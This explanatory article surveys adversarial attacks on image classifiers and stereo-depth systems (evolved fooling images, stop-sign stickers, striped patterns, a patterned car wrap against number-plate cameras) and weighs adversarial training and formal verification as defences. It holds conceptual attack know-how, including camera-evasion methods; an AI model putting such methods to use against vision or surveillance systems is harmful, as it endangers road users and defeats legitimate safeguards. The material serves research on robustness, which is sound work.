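# Can adversarial training and formal verification cover a whole family of unusual inputs, such as noise or graffiti?

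## How image models fail on noise and graffiti

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "stop sign" or "tabby cat", and gives each class a confidence score. Almost all classifiers today are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. Engineers train a network by repeatedly adjusting those numbers until its outputs match the labels on a large collection of example pictures. A good classifier is usually right about new pictures that resemble those examples, but it can be badly wrong and highly confident about pictures that don't, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. For example, it can classify a stop sign with a few stickers on it as a speed limit sign, or pure static as a lion.

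An engineer who finds one of these failures can add the image to the training set with its correct label and retrain the model, but this fixes only that failure. Adversarial training and formal verification are meant to do more than fix single failures. Researchers disagree about whether either method can cover an entire family of unusual inputs, such as all graffiti or all noise, and part of the disagreement is about what covering a family would mean.

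### From pixels to confidences

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. In a greyscale image, each pixel is one number, from 0 for black to 255 for white; a colour image has three numbers per pixel. The classifier puts these numbers through many layers of arithmetic to produce a raw score for each class. A last step, called the softmax, converts the raw scores into confidences, which are positive numbers that add up to one, or 100%.

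An image classifier with a fixed list of classes can't output "none of the above" unless someone put it on the list. It runs the same calculations on static as on a photograph, and some class always gets the highest score.

The forced choice explains why static gets a label, but not why it gets one at 99% confidence. The softmax also allows a network to spread its confidence evenly, at 0.1% for each of 1,000 classes, and anyone reading that output would know to ignore it. The word "confidence" is a little misleading, because the number reflects how far one class's score stands above the others. No step in the calculation checks whether the picture looks like anything in the training data.

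### Altered inputs and meaningless inputs

A stop sign with a name sprayed across its lower half is an altered input. Something has been added, but drivers still recognize the sign, so there is a clear right answer. Static on an old television with no signal is a meaningless input, because people see none of the model's classes in it, whatever label the model may attach.

Noise can fall into either group, because a slightly grainy photograph of a cat still shows a cat, while an image of pure static does not.

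Good behaviour differs between the two cases. For the sprayed stop sign, the model should still answer "stop sign", and a tester can mark the answer right or wrong. For the static, every class on the list is wrong, so the best a model can do is keep all its confidences low or, if its designers gave it the option, decline to answer. Training a network to keep its answer when someone alters the picture is plainly useful for the sign. The effect of that training on the static is much less obvious, because there was no correct answer to keep.

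A few more terms will recur throughout.

An *adversarial example* is an input chosen to make a model err. It can be an altered version of an ordinary input, or it can be meaningless. A *threat model* is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do, and of what counts as a failure. A *perturbation set* is the exact set of altered versions of an input that the model must handle correctly.

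The most common perturbation set in research is the *norm ball*, which contains every input within a fixed distance of the original. For a photograph, it might contain every version in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Most people would not notice such a change. The norm ball is popular partly because a computer can check membership by simple subtraction. Graffiti falls outside this 8-step ball because a black sticker over white lettering changes fairly few pixels, but by nearly the full 255 steps.

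*Adversarial training* trains a model on the worst altered inputs that a search finds at each step. *Formal verification* proves mathematically that a model meets a stated condition on every input in a stated set. Both methods need someone to first describe the set of inputs that the search or proof will cover.

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on the vision systems of cars, sorts them by three points of entry: the training data, the model itself, and the input. Noise and graffiti belong to the input, since they change what reaches the camera. Attacks on the input alone vary widely. *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways* (Laskov, 2026) picks out two examples from the survey, a flashlight that makes a 30 km/h sign read as 80 and a T-shirt print that hides the person wearing it. A perturbation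 set designed for stickers on signs would include neither.

### Confident labels for unrecognisable pictures

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) reported the founding experiment on meaningless inputs, a search for pictures that two well-known networks would score as high as possible on each class. LeNet reads handwritten digits and misread fewer than 1% of its test images. AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection with 1.3 million training images. Its top answer was wrong about 43% of the time, close to the best published result from two years earlier.

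The search was evolutionary. A program made random changes to pictures, kept the one the network scored highest for each class, and then changed those again, for hundreds or thousands of rounds. In one version, the program changed pixels independently, and the results look like static. In the other, it changed a compact set of instructions for drawing shapes, which produced stripes, symmetries and repeated motifs.

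In fewer than 50 rounds, the search found static that LeNet labelled as each of the ten digits with 99.99% confidence, and it did the same with patterned images. AlexNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 rounds of static, its median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only about 22%, although the search reached 99% or more for 45 classes. With patterned images, the median was 88% after 5,000 rounds, about as high as AlexNet's confidence on real photographs.

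The experiment showed that a simple search can find a great variety of static images that get confident labels. It does not show that any static fools any network, because these images had survived a long selection for high scores, and for most ImageNet classes selection among static failed. The experiment also did not measure how often static from a broken camera would get a confident label.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same weakness when they averaged the confidences of three different ImageNet networks and searched again. They still found pictures that scored 90% or more for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

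Their leading hypothesis is that a picture so unlike the training data can score high because a classifier learns borders between classes. These borders divide the whole space of possible images, including the vast regions that contain no training pictures. The region classified as "starfish" may therefore be much larger than the part that real starfish photographs occupy. A picture deep inside that region, far from any border, can get a high confidence without resembling a starfish, as long as it has the features that separate starfish from the other classes. The evolved starfish picture has the orange of the animal and the blue of water, and the evolved baseball has red stitching on white. People can often see why the network gave a label once they know it, though they wouldn't guess it from the picture alone.

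The researchers also added the fooling pictures to the training set as an extra class and retrained each network. When they ran the search again, they found that retraining had helped one network but not the other.

Retraining on fooling images failed to protect the digit network. The team began with 6,000 fooling images in an eleventh class, added 1,000 more after each new search, and continued for 15 rounds, by which time the extra class made up a quarter of the training images. Each retrained network learned to recognise the old fooling images, but a new search always found others that fooled it with 99.99% confidence.

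Retraining worked much better on ImageNet. After one round with 9,000 fooling pictures, about seven times as many as an ordinary class holds, the median confidence that the search could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The team suspected that computer-drawn patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from pen strokes. To check what the network had learned, they tested it on 70 pictures from PicBreeder, a website where people use the same kind of drawing program to breed recognizable images. The retrained network put 45 of the 70 in the class for computer-drawn patterns, though its training had included no pictures like these.

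The retraining had an effect beyond the pictures in the training set, but the family it covered was roughly "pictures made with this drawing program". People can recognise objects in some of those pictures, and the family has no clear connection with static or with patterns from other sources. Because 11.7% is a median, the search may still have done well on some individual classes.

### Stickers on a stop sign

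The standard reference on altered inputs is an experiment with road signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested whether an attack could work in the physical world, where distance, viewing angle and light keep changing and nobody can alter individual pixels. They assumed an attacker who had full knowledge of the classifier but could change only the sign. The attacker had to make the classifier give a particular wrong answer, using additions that could pass for ordinary vandalism.

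The team built two classifiers. One was trained to recognize 17 common American signs and scored 91% on its test set. The other was trained on German signs, with American stop signs swapped in, and scored 95.7%. For the laboratory test, the team photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the road test, they fixed a smartphone to a car, drove towards the sign from about 250 feet at no more than 20 mph, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. They counted a position only if the classifier identified the clean sign correctly from there, so that any error could be attributed to the stickers alone.

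| What the team added to the stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory photographs with the intended wrong answer | Road frames with the intended wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers in the form of graffiti lettering | American signs | 66.67% | no road test |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The attack's target class was "Speed Limit 45" for the American classifier and "Speed Limit 80" for the German one. The American classifier labeled the clean sign correctly from every position.

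The American classifier was often less confident in its errors than these percentages might suggest. Across the 15 laboratory photographs, its confidence in "Speed Limit 45" ranged from 37% to 79%, and in several close-up shots it gave "Stop" around 30%. The graffiti lettering missed its target in five photographs, and in four of those the classifier still classified the sign as "Stop". A system that acted only on confident answers would have caught some of these errors, but it would have missed many of the German classifier's errors, because that classifier often gave the wrong sign 98% or 99% confidence.

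The results also call for caution because the team cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled the frame, as the classifier required. With looser, partly random crops, the stickers produced the intended answer 70% of the time on one classifier and 60% on the other, though at least 90% of the answers were still wrong. A car does not receive neatly cropped signs, so it needs a detector, a model that finds the objects in a scene and then names them. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts that a group under Lu soon tried the stickers on the best detectors of the time and did not fool them. The original team then improved the attack, and in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* they produced stop signs that detectors mislabelled or missed.

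Neither side in this exchange was wrong, because each test covered one particular set of stickers. The detectors withstood the first stickers and failed on the later ones. A computer designed all of them. Eykholt and colleagues set their work beside a photograph of real graffiti on a stop sign to show how alike the two look, but they did not measure how often real graffiti misleads a classifier. As with the static, they showed that some graffiti-like marks mislead classifiers. How common such marks are depends on whether anyone is looking for them.

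### Stripes and a patterned car in 2026

Image models newer than AlexNet and the 17-sign classifier still have this problem, although the newest evidence is uneven.

*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that black and white stripes can disrupt the depth perception of vehicles and robots that use stereo cameras, which are two cameras mounted side by side. The finding comes from a team led by Sara Rampazzi, working with two universities in Japan. Stereo software matches each point in the left image with the same point in the right one and calculates distance from the offset between them. Evenly spaced stripes can cause false matches because they look alike. When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, an autonomous vehicle's perception system placed part of it closer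 than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

The output here is a distance rather than a class label, but the input is still altered in the sense above, because the stripes do not change the true distance. The finding is more worrying than another sticker attack because the team saw the same weakness in several sensors, several conventional algorithms and several AI models, and because a fence can cause the error without any attacker. "These things can also happen naturally," Rampazzi said.

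The university's announcement does not give the size of the errors. Related work suggests that they can be large, though it tested a scratched lens rather than a striped fence. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers scratched one of the two lenses of a commercial stereo camera. In the affected region, the system reported a surface about 2 metres away when the real one was 21 metres away.

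Results for patterns themselves are mixed. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *DepthVanish* that simple repeated textures mislead stereo systems in digital tests but do poorly as physical patches and need further design. In *Cheating Stereo Matching*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) made stereo models estimate depth wrongly by covering an object's whole surface with a designed texture instead of using a patch. The Florida claim that a simple pattern is enough on real hardware therefore goes further than the earlier results suggest, so the error figures will matter.

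Rampazzi's team also built defences. They wanted to remove the cause "instead of just adding more data on it", in Rampazzi's words, so they did not rely on training with more examples of troublesome patterns. They changed the conventional algorithms to recognise repetition and avoid settling on a false match, and modified the AI models to respond differently when such patterns appear. If this works, it would be one way to deal with a whole family of inputs at once. The approach is possible because the mechanism behind this family is known, whereas nobody has a comparably clear account of what all misleading graffiti have in common.

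The patterned car got more publicity, but the evidence for it is thinner. In August 2026 Bill Swearingen, a security professional, presented a project called noRecognition at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that he and the video makers Donut Media had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a computer-generated pattern and driven it past a roadside camera from Flock, a company whose cameras read number plates. Swearingen said, "We proved it was effective." He also said he had run about 31 million tests and that his system had produced patterns to defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried.

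Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes the video of the test, which came out a few weeks later. With no wrap on the car, the camera's software detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. It still detected the car when the pattern covered the whole body, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only when the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. Swearingen says the camera saves a picture only above 75% confidence.

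The measured result covers one car and one camera, with success in the most extreme of three conditions. The other claims rest on the word of the maker, who has a financial interest in them because he sells clothing with the patterns. His crowdfunding had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, according to the Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*

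His claim about the 11 detectors may mean only that each can be beaten by some pattern, which is much easier than beating all 11 with the same one. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), he explains that a pattern that beats one model often fails against several others, and that he is still searching for one that works on many at once. According to the article, he keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators cannot train their models on them. He evidently expects such training to make the patterns less effective. He also says that his system generates new patterns every minute.

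### What it would mean to cover the family

Most of these experiments test only whether a particular attack succeeded on a particular model. Engineers can check this quickly, and a defender who retrains a model on last month's patterns may well be able to report that they no longer work. The digit networks of Nguyen and colleagues passed that test after every retraining but failed on the next batch of patterns each time.

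Testing every image in the family is impractical. If each pixel in a 28 by 28 image of a handwritten digit can change by up to 8 steps, the number of different images in that small norm ball is more than 700 digits long, and a photograph has far more pixels. Testing only a sample can't settle the question if the model gets every image right, even with a million images, although a single error is enough to show that the model does not hold on the whole family.

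How much it matters that a model fails on one input in a family depends on where the inputs come from. If they arise by chance, as with weather or a striped fence, a failure that almost never occurs may be tolerable, and engineers need to know how often it happens. Rarity is less reassuring when there is an attacker, who will search for the input that causes the failure and use it as often as they like.

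Adversarial training and formal verification should therefore be judged by whether the model behaves correctly on every input in the family, not just by whether a particular attack fails. Behaving correctly means still giving the right answer when an input has been altered, and giving no class a high confidence when an input is meaningless.

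## The case for adversarial training

The main argument for adversarial training is that a model that gets the hardest picture in a family right should get the rest right too. Engineers can't test every image in even a small norm ball, but they don't have to if a program can find the worst one. On this view, they have covered a family once they can search it for the worst case and have trained the model until the search finds no more errors. The family can be a norm ball or any other set of altered pictures that a program can search by comparing how badly the model does on different ones.

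### Why tiny changes add up

The search is worthwhile only if the worst case is much worse than the average one. A very simple classifier shows why it often is. It multiplies each pixel value by a number called a weight, adds the results to get a score, and picks one of two classes based on whether the score is above or below zero.

A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, and an attacker may change each value by 8/255. To lower the score, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0003, but together they lower it by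 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, which is enough to reduce confidence in the right class from 62% to 38%.

Random noise of the same strength shifts the score far less than a designed change does, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01, random noise typically shifts the score by about 0.017, roughly 55 times less than the designed change. A model can therefore do well on thousands of randomly noisy copies of a picture and still fail on one copy designed to fool it.

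In this classifier, the signs of the weights give the worst case immediately. A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but for any picture a program can calculate the gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if each pixel value rose slightly. The program can use the gradient in place of the weights, but the gradient changes as the picture changes, so the program has to alter the picture in small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

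### Training on the worst picture

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the goal of training into a formula that researchers still use:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Here x is a training picture, y is its correct label, and δ is the change to the picture, with one number for each pixel value. S is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The loss, L, measures how wrong the model is. It is usually minus the logarithm of the model's confidence in the correct class, so it is about 0.01 at 99% confidence and 4.6 at 1%. The attacker's task is "max over δ in S", which means finding the permitted change that makes the loss largest. E averages this worst-case loss over the pictures and labels that the model is meant to handle. θ stands for all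 the adjustable numbers in the network, and the engineer's task, "min over θ", is to choose them so that this average is as small as possible.

The formula uses the largest loss that any permitted change to a picture can cause. If that loss is small, no permitted change fools the model, whatever method the attacker used to find it.

Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with a search called projected gradient descent. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, each pixel value could move by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 could end up anywhere between 112 and 128. The program starts from a random point in the ball, where this value might be 123. At each step, it runs the network on the altered picture, calculates the gradient and uses only its sign, adding 2 if a higher value would raise the loss and subtracting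 2 if it would lower it. It does the same for the other 3,071 values at once. If the sign stays positive, the value goes to 125, then 127, then 129, which is out of bounds, so the program sets it back to 128, a correction called "projection".

After seven rounds the search stops, and the program adjusts the network slightly to reduce its loss on the altered picture, using the original label. When the same picture comes up again, the network has changed, and the search starts from a new random point. For the digit networks that kept failing on new unrecognisable images, the search was run afresh only once per retraining, so their failure is weaker evidence against adversarial training than it might seem.

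Danskin's theorem supports the adjustment step. It implies that improving the network on the worst picture also reduces the worst-case loss, provided that the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly here, and Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead. They ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses were all close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would find much worse pictures, but allowed that isolated ones might exist.

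On handwritten digits, where each pixel could change by 30% of its range, their network still got 89.3% right under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10 the figure was 45.8%. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures to 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Small networks trained adversarially sometimes learned nothing useful and gave every picture the same label.

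### Searching beyond the norm ball

S doesn't have to be a norm ball in the formula, and researchers have used sets that are more like the families of inputs people care about.

Rotations and shifts are a good place to start because three numbers are enough to describe any combination of them. A photograph turned by 20 degrees differs from the original at nearly every pixel, though people recognise it easily. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. Searching a grid of 775 combinations for ones that caused errors cut the accuracy of ordinary networks from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Following the gradient worked badly because the loss has many local maxima.

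The full grid was too slow to use at every training step. Engstrom and colleagues instead drew ten random transformations of each picture and trained on the one the model handled worst, which made training about six times slower. They also tried taking a majority vote of the model's predictions on several randomly transformed copies. Their best ImageNet model was 56% accurate against the grid search, compared with 34% for a model trained on random rotations and shifts.

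For this family, the search is close to complete. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) compared a similar grid with a finer one of 7,500 transformations and found accuracy only slightly lower on the finer grid. But the trained models still misclassify 44% of ImageNet pictures in at least one position. The family also excludes larger angles and any other change made at the same time, and Engstrom and colleagues found that adding small pixel changes to the rotations lowered accuracy further.

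Another way to widen the search is to combine several norm balls. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined three, each using a different measure of distance. With pixel values between 0 and 1, they set the limits at 0.03 for the largest change to any one value, 0.5 for the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and 12 for the sum of the absolute changes. The last limit lets an attacker turn 12 values from black to white.

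At each step, their search tries three moves, one for each measure. It pulls each result back inside the ball for that measure and keeps the one with the highest loss. The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under attack. In the last column, a picture counts as correct only if the network withstood every attack of every kind.

| Changes used in training | Largest change limited | Euclidean distance limited | Sum of changes limited | All attacks |
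|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change limited | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Euclidean distance limited | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Sum of changes limited | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| All three together | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The combined network lost less than three points of accuracy on the first kind of attack and did best on the other two. This is encouraging for the idea of covering a large family by combining smaller ones, but the results depend on how they are combined. Running three separate searches and training on the worst result gave only 34.9% accuracy against all attacks, while training on all three results gave 40.6%.

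Even the union of the three balls is small. A picture with faint grain throughout and a few bright pixels lies outside all of them. A sticker of 7 by 7 pixels also does; it covers 147 colour values and can change them by far more than 12 in total.

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) defines the family as every image an attacker can make by placing one sticker, a rectangle of fixed size, anywhere in the picture and filling it with any pattern. The search first slides a plain grey rectangle over every position to find where it most increases the classifier's loss, then runs projected gradient descent on the pixels inside. A faster version uses the gradient to pick a few promising positions and tries only those.

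Networks trained on norm balls got fewer than half the signs right under the stronger versions of Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign sticker attack. The network trained on rectangles got over 90% right, or about 85% with the faster search. It also recognised every clean stop sign, and its accuracy across all types of sign was about 95%, a few points below that of an ordinary network.

This is the most direct evidence that adversarial training can help with graffiti, but it comes from only 40 stop signs with digitally added stickers. The training covers a single rectangle of one size, and squares worked much better than long rectangles on the signs. The search for where to place the rectangle can also miss bad cases, because the most damaging place for a grey rectangle may not be the most damaging place for a patterned one.

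Fog and changing light are harder to write down as rules. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) learns the family from pairs of pictures, one clean and one altered. A network called a conditional variational autoencoder learns to represent each alteration as a short list of numbers, called a code, and to recreate the altered picture from the clean one and the code. The perturbation set is every picture the network can produce from the clean one using codes within a chosen distance of a central point. Adversarial training then searches through codes instead of pixels, so one small step might thicken the fog or turn it into blur.

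They tried this on CIFAR-10 with 12 kinds of severe blur, weather and digital damage. At the middle of three distances, adversarial training gave 66.1% accuracy in the worst case, against 37.2% for training directly on the damaged pictures and 17.8% for ordinary training. Accuracy on clean pictures was barely lower, at 94.6% against 95.2%. At the largest distance, worst-case accuracy fell to 55.6%. In a separate experiment on photographs of indoor scenes under different lighting, adversarial training raised worst-case accuracy at labelling materials from 27.1% to 35.4%.

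The learned set's coverage depends on the training examples. Wong and Kolter proved that a well-trained network of this type can produce close approximations of the altered pictures it learned from. Their proof does not extend to every fog that might occur, and about a quarter of the alterations in their data had codes beyond the largest distance they tested. To apply the method to graffiti, someone would have to collect pictures of the same signs with and without graffiti. The collection would presumably contain little of what a determined attacker might draw.

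All four families consist of altered inputs, but pure static has no correct label to use as y. An engineer could instead train the model to spread its confidence evenly across the labels. That is a different goal, and success on the four families above is no evidence that training would achieve it.

### How far to trust the search

If a search finds no picture that fools the network, either none exists or the search missed it. The third network in the table above is an example of the second case. It held up reasonably well against the gradient search it had trained on, but its accuracy fell to 7.9% when Maini and colleagues added attacks that don't use gradients. Researchers call this gradient masking, which means that the errors remain but the gradients are no longer a useful guide to them.

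Many other defences have failed because of masking. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed an attack for each of thirteen defences from leading conferences and defeated them all, although most of the original papers had already included attacks adapted to the defence. They chose the thirteen for variety and reported every result, so they did not just select easy targets.

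One of the thirteen defences switched off all but the most active units in each layer of the network. A tiny change to the picture could change which units stayed on and make the output jump, so the gradient was nearly useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues instead followed a smoother gradient, estimated from 20,000 slightly altered copies of the picture. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 50% to 0.16%. The network had also been adversarially trained, but the extra defence made it weaker than adversarial training alone, because the search used in training could no longer find pictures that fooled the network.

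Researchers have now broken more than thirty published defences, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether AI agents could do the same work. The benchmark gave language models the code of 75 defences and counted an attack as successful if it cut accuracy to less than half its normal level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 defences that had been rewritten as clear teaching exercises. On the other 51, which were in their original research code, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11.

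Most failures came in the early steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 defences into a usable form and obtained gradients from 22, and no model broke any of the 16 written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow. A simple one-step attack worked 13 times, and a full attack nearly always followed. Agents have become much better at handling messy code since early 2025, so 11 of 51 probably seriously underestimates what they can do now. Tramèr and colleagues had written that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. That was already partly wrong in 2025, and a defence that looks strong only because few experts have had time to attack it is now likely to be broken soon.

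Adversarial training has withstood these attacks much better than other defenses, but its measured accuracy still depends on the attacks used. The usual reference is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model. Any robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit, since a better attack can only lower it.

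Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that AutoAttack doesn't show how close it has come to the worst case. They built their own sets of attacks and tried them on 13 defences for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 when they limited the largest change to any value, and on at least 12 when they limited Euclidean distance. They also found that the order of the leaderboard depends heavily on the size of the permitted change. All ten ImageNet models they ranked moved by at least two places when they varied it, so a model that ranks first at 8/255 may not be the best choice at 12/255.

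### The small norm ball is still unfinished

The most studied case is CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per value. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set a record of 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous best. Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured on unaltered images, is close to 100%. Their model trained on hundreds of millions of computer-generated images and needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though the task has only ten classes and thumbnail-sized images.

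They wanted to know whether more of the same would close the gap. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million pictures of varying quality and fitted curves to the results. In the simplest case, the curve has the form

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of adjustable numbers in the network, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the training set grow. E stays, and it corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%, even with unlimited training pictures of perfect quality. Matching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

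The figure of 10³⁰ is only a rough estimate, because it extrapolates from several hundred experiments by many orders of magnitude and assumes that the type of network and the training method stay the same. Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record by about a point with a much smaller network and the same training budget. Still, the curve makes it very unlikely that scale alone will be enough.

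To compare people with the record model, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 altered test pictures that had fooled it. GPT-4 labelled them too. The people got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would also have been right on every picture the model got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

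Researchers chose this norm ball because changes within it should be too small to matter, but it contains pictures that have lost their original meaning. To get a perfect score, a model would have to label a picture a horse when people see something else. Without these invalid pictures, the model's accuracy rises to 79.49%, so it still fails on about one in five pictures that people can recognize. The human study was small and all the raters belonged to the research team, so the exact share of invalid pictures is uncertain. But invalid pictures explain only a minority of the model's errors.

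### What the method has achieved

Defenders of adversarial training can accept nearly all of this and still make a good case. Robust accuracy on the standard CIFAR-10 test rose from 45.8% in 2017 to 73.71% in 2024, even though the later figure was measured against a harder set of attacks. The method also carries over to new families of inputs more easily than most other ideas in the field. It has worked to some degree on rotations, stickers, fog and lighting, in each case because someone found a way to search the family for inputs that fool the model.

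Supporters can also point out that the search for adversarial inputs seems to work well in the settings researchers have studied most. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, AutoAttack typically lowers the accuracy of adversarially trained models by only about one point compared with projected gradient descent. Defences that relied on gradient masking lost tens of points under proper attacks. A robust model's mistakes also seem more like human ones. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pictures designed to fool robust networks fooled people more easily than pictures designed to fool ordinary networks. This suggests that adversarial training pushes a network towards features that people also use.

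The best reply to the objection that adversarial training offers no proof is that attackers have to search too. If the strongest known searches find nothing, a real attacker may find nothing either. Mądry and colleagues compare this with cryptography, where a code only has to resist attackers with realistic computing power. I think the comparison is fair as a goal, but it makes current models sound more secure than they are. Users trust a good cipher because decades of attacks on it have failed, whereas known attacks still succeed against the record CIFAR-10 model on about a quarter of the test pictures.

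## The case for formal verification

A search for errors can miss some, and nobody can test every altered picture. A mathematical proof avoids both problems because it can cover infinitely many cases without testing each one. For example, x² + 1 is positive for every real number x because a square is never negative. A neural network is also a formula, though a far longer one, made of multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations. A program can therefore analyze every input in a set at once.

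Formal verification usually produces a certificate, which is a proof that no member of one input's perturbation set changes the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. Unlike accuracy under attack, which is an upper limit on a model's robustness, certified accuracy is a lower limit, because no future attack within the set can push the model's accuracy below it.

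*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes research on attacks and defences as a cat-and-mouse game and argues that certificates are a way out. If certification worked fully for graffiti, a carmaker could state that no sticker below a certain size will make its classifier misread a particular sign, whoever designs the sticker.

### Bounding a small network by hand

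The simplest proofs follow ranges of values through a network instead of single values. Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and one output:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) − 2 · ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

ReLU, a very common building block of image networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose y is the correct class's score minus its rival's, and ties go to the correct class. Then the classifier is right on every input in a set if y is never negative on that set.

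The table works this out for two sets of inputs, from the top row down.

| Quantity | Smaller set | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| x2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| x1 − x2 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.7 |
| x1 + x2 − 1 | −0.5 to −0.1 | −0.7 to 0.1 |
| 2 · ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| y | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.2 to 0.7 |

On the smaller set, y is at least 0.1, which completes the proof. On the larger set, the calculated lower bound is −0.2, so the proof fails, even though y never drops below zero there. This happens because the calculation bounds the two terms separately, although both depend on the same x1. For y to reach −0.2, the first term would have to be 0, which requires x1 to be at most 0.4, and the second would have to be 0.2, which requires x1 to be 0.7.

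Splitting the set into two cases makes the proof work. If x1 is at most 0.6, then x1 + x2 − 1 is at most 0, so the second term is zero and y can't be negative. If x1 is at least 0.6, the first term is at least 0.2 and the second is at most 0.2, so again y can't be negative. A program that isn't given the split point can repeatedly halve the range of x1, and here it would finish after two rounds.

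Splitting quickly multiplies the number of cases. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture once would give 2^3,072 cases, a number with 925 digits. Many verifiers instead split on the ReLUs, treating positive and negative inputs to a ReLU as separate cases. Each ReLU whose input could have either sign can double the number of cases, so 50 of them can produce about 10^15. The problem is NP-complete, as Mangal and colleagues point out, so every known method can take exponentially long on the hardest cases.

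The best verifiers reduce the number of cases by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines, which gives better bounds because it preserves some of the connection between terms. On the larger set above, ReLU(x1 − x2) is at least 0.25 · (x1 − x2), and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is at most 0.125 · (x1 + x2 − 0.3). Substituting these bounds into the formula cancels x1 and gives y ≥ 0.075 − 0.5 · x2, which is never less than −0.125. This bound is closer to the true minimum than −0.2 but still doesn't give a proof, so the verifier would also have to split the problem into cases.

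### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition, most recently described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a condition and a time limit. The verifier must prove that the condition holds for every input in the set or produce one that violates it.

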